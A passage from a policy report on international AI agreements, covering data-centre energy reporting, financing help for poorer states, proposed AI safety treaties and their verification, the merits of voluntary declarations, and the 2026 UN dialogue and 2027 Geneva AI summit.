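States could report how much electricity and water their data centres use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews ways to detect large data centres from outside, including satellite images, infrared sensors and records of energy consumption. It considers them as ways to find places where developers might train dangerous models, and it excludes environmental risks. But the same measurements could be used to check a state's energy report.

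States would resist disclosing the location and power supply of their data centres because these details reveal roughly how much AI computing a country has, which matters to military planners. After the drone strikes in the Gulf, no government will treat the location as harmless information. Annual national totals would reveal less and be enough for most climate purposes, but they wouldn't help another state find a secret training run.

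#### Helping poorer states pay

Many states couldn't carry out the other five duties with their present resources. At the UN dialogue in July, Costa Rica's co-chair said that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*, automatic transcript). According to eTrade for all, developing countries need help with AI evaluation, procurement standards and incident reporting.

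The UN secretary-general has sent the General Assembly a report on ways to finance AI capacity through voluntary funding, as the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) notes. Voluntary funds tend to suffer from the free-rider problem in the table, because each donor can leave the others to pay.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, offers a better model. Rich countries pay into a fund that covers poorer countries' extra costs of complying, and members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty. Every UN member has joined. Companies could find substitutes for the chemicals, an advantage that an AI agreement would lack because nobody has a substitute for advanced AI.

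Payments are easy to verify, but it is hard to tell whether they are new, since a donor can relabel existing aid. Donors will also want to know how the money was spent, but a poorer state might refuse if this meant opening its ministries to foreign auditors.

### The treaties researchers have proposed

Most proposals for AI treaties aim to prevent disasters rather than prepare for them. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers could continue work on such a model only if national AI safety institutes tested it and judged its risks acceptable. Otherwise, the state would have to make the developer pause. Auditors would also examine the developer's security and risk management.

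The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and the US and China would have to join for it to be effective. States would verify compliance mainly by tracking AI chips. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible method, followed by detecting data centres remotely and by inspections. They rank built-in devices that report a chip's location or activity last, because these need more research.

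An audit of risk management could look at a developer's own emergency plans, but the treaty does not require states to warn or help each other, or to keep an ambulance service running. Scholefield and colleagues want countries to set up incident reporting beforehand, partly because evidence of real harm could persuade the public and politicians that a treaty is necessary.

Some researchers prefer a framework convention, in which states first agree on broad aims and later add detailed protocols, as they did on climate change. One of these protocols could cover resilience. However, the broad agreement could take years, and the protocols might never follow. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who support the idea, therefore suggest listing the protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each.

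Robert Trager and his co-authors have another proposal, which would create the kind of penalty the hypothetical example requires. An international body would certify countries that enforce safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This would be a strong incentive if the US and China both took part, but a fairly weak one if either stayed out, because customers could buy from that country instead.

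Access to technology can also serve as a reward. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that nuclear-armed states would pursue disarmament. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses this bargain as a model for AI but warns that AI develops much faster than diplomats negotiate, and that companies could capture the institution meant to oversee them.

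*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records another reason for doubt, which is that governments have no common understanding of AI's dangers like the one the bombing of Hiroshima gave them about nuclear weapons. This doubt applies most to limits on dangerous models. Chernobyl is a closer comparison for duties to warn and help, and governments agreed on such duties after that accident even though they disagreed about whether nuclear power was worth having.

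### The case for voluntary texts

Voluntary texts can usually be adopted faster than binding ones. A treaty must be negotiated, signed and, as with the Council of Europe's convention on AI, ratified by enough parties to enter into force. A declaration isn't legally binding and takes effect when leaders endorse it.

The 1986 convention on notification of nuclear accidents entered into force only six months after Chernobyl, but negotiators already had texts to work from. In the two years before the accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency assistance. Governments had largely ignored them, but after the accident they served as a basis for the conventions on notification and assistance. Voluntary texts on AI incidents could do the same if they contain definitions and procedures that negotiators could copy, which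 the New Delhi declaration lacks.

Non-binding agreements attract more members. The US, which rejects global governance of AI, endorsed the New Delhi declaration along with China and Russia, and a binding text would probably have lost the support of at least one of them. A warning network that includes both the US and China without obliging them to report is more useful in most emergencies than a treaty that neither has joined.

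The third advantage is room to learn. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would set the threshold for regulating a model anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. Any threshold would also have to fall as developers found ways to do more with less computing. Two researchers want to revise it every couple of months, which few treaties could manage. Gomez and colleagues found blind spots in their own incident criteria when they first tried them, and a voluntary form is much easier to correct than a ratified treaty.

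Legal force does not guarantee results. A 2022 study that Scholefield and colleagues cite found that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance did better, as did those with ways to enforce them.

The main weakness of voluntary texts is that they leave the numbers in the table unchanged, so a state that saves 6 by not paying still saves 6 after signing a declaration. They are therefore best suited to duties that cost little or mostly benefit the state itself, such as exercises and fallbacks. Expensive help for others requires a binding commitment from each state to pay a share. Warnings are easy to send, but a state can be harmed by admitting to an incident. A short list of incidents that states must report, with protection for those that do, is therefore probably the best candidate for a first treaty.

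### What is on the table in New York and Geneva

The UN dialogue's first session, in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the secretary-general, António Guterres, told the session that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs' summary found growing agreement in four areas: AI's promise for development, the divide between rich and poor countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The co-chairs did not list outages or emergency response.

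*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three legal scholars for EJIL: Talk!, reached a similar view. It found that states were divided over human rights and said very little about where to address risks to peace and security. The theme most likely to lead to commitments was access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. Resilience could benefit if "access" came to include the means to cope when AI fails, though so far the word has mostly referred to computing power, data and skills.

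Costa Rica's proposal is more useful for emergencies. Under it, countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the next session, in May 2027. Agreeing on terms is harder than it sounds because the same word can imply different duties. A speaker from the Indian company Infosys told the same meeting that in one ISO standard "transparency" means a model that people can explain, while in the EU's AI Act it means logs and other evidence. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that investigators in different countries would also need reliable ways to identify the model involved and to send out coordinated fixes.

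The Geneva summit follows on 21 and 22 June, about a month after the New York session. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its priorities are prosperity for all and trustworthy, safe use of AI, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The Federal Council (2026) announced in August that it wants partnerships, initiatives and "joint approaches" that last beyond the summit, but the Swiss government has not proposed any binding text.

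GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) recommends a few practical tools that other countries can reuse, and "not a universal treaty process". It draws on a roundtable and 52 written submissions from Swiss and international experts, which it does not present as a representative sample. The contributors were frustrated with summits that produce only principles. Much of their interest was in open AI infrastructure that does not depend on a few dominant providers, which would help with an outage like the one in June 2026.

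Some of the duties above would suit a summit of this kind. The main event will probably cost around CHF 6 million, more than the whole British grant programme for resilience. A test of national contact points would cost far less. Governments could name their contacts in Geneva, call them unannounced over the following year and publish how many calls were answered.
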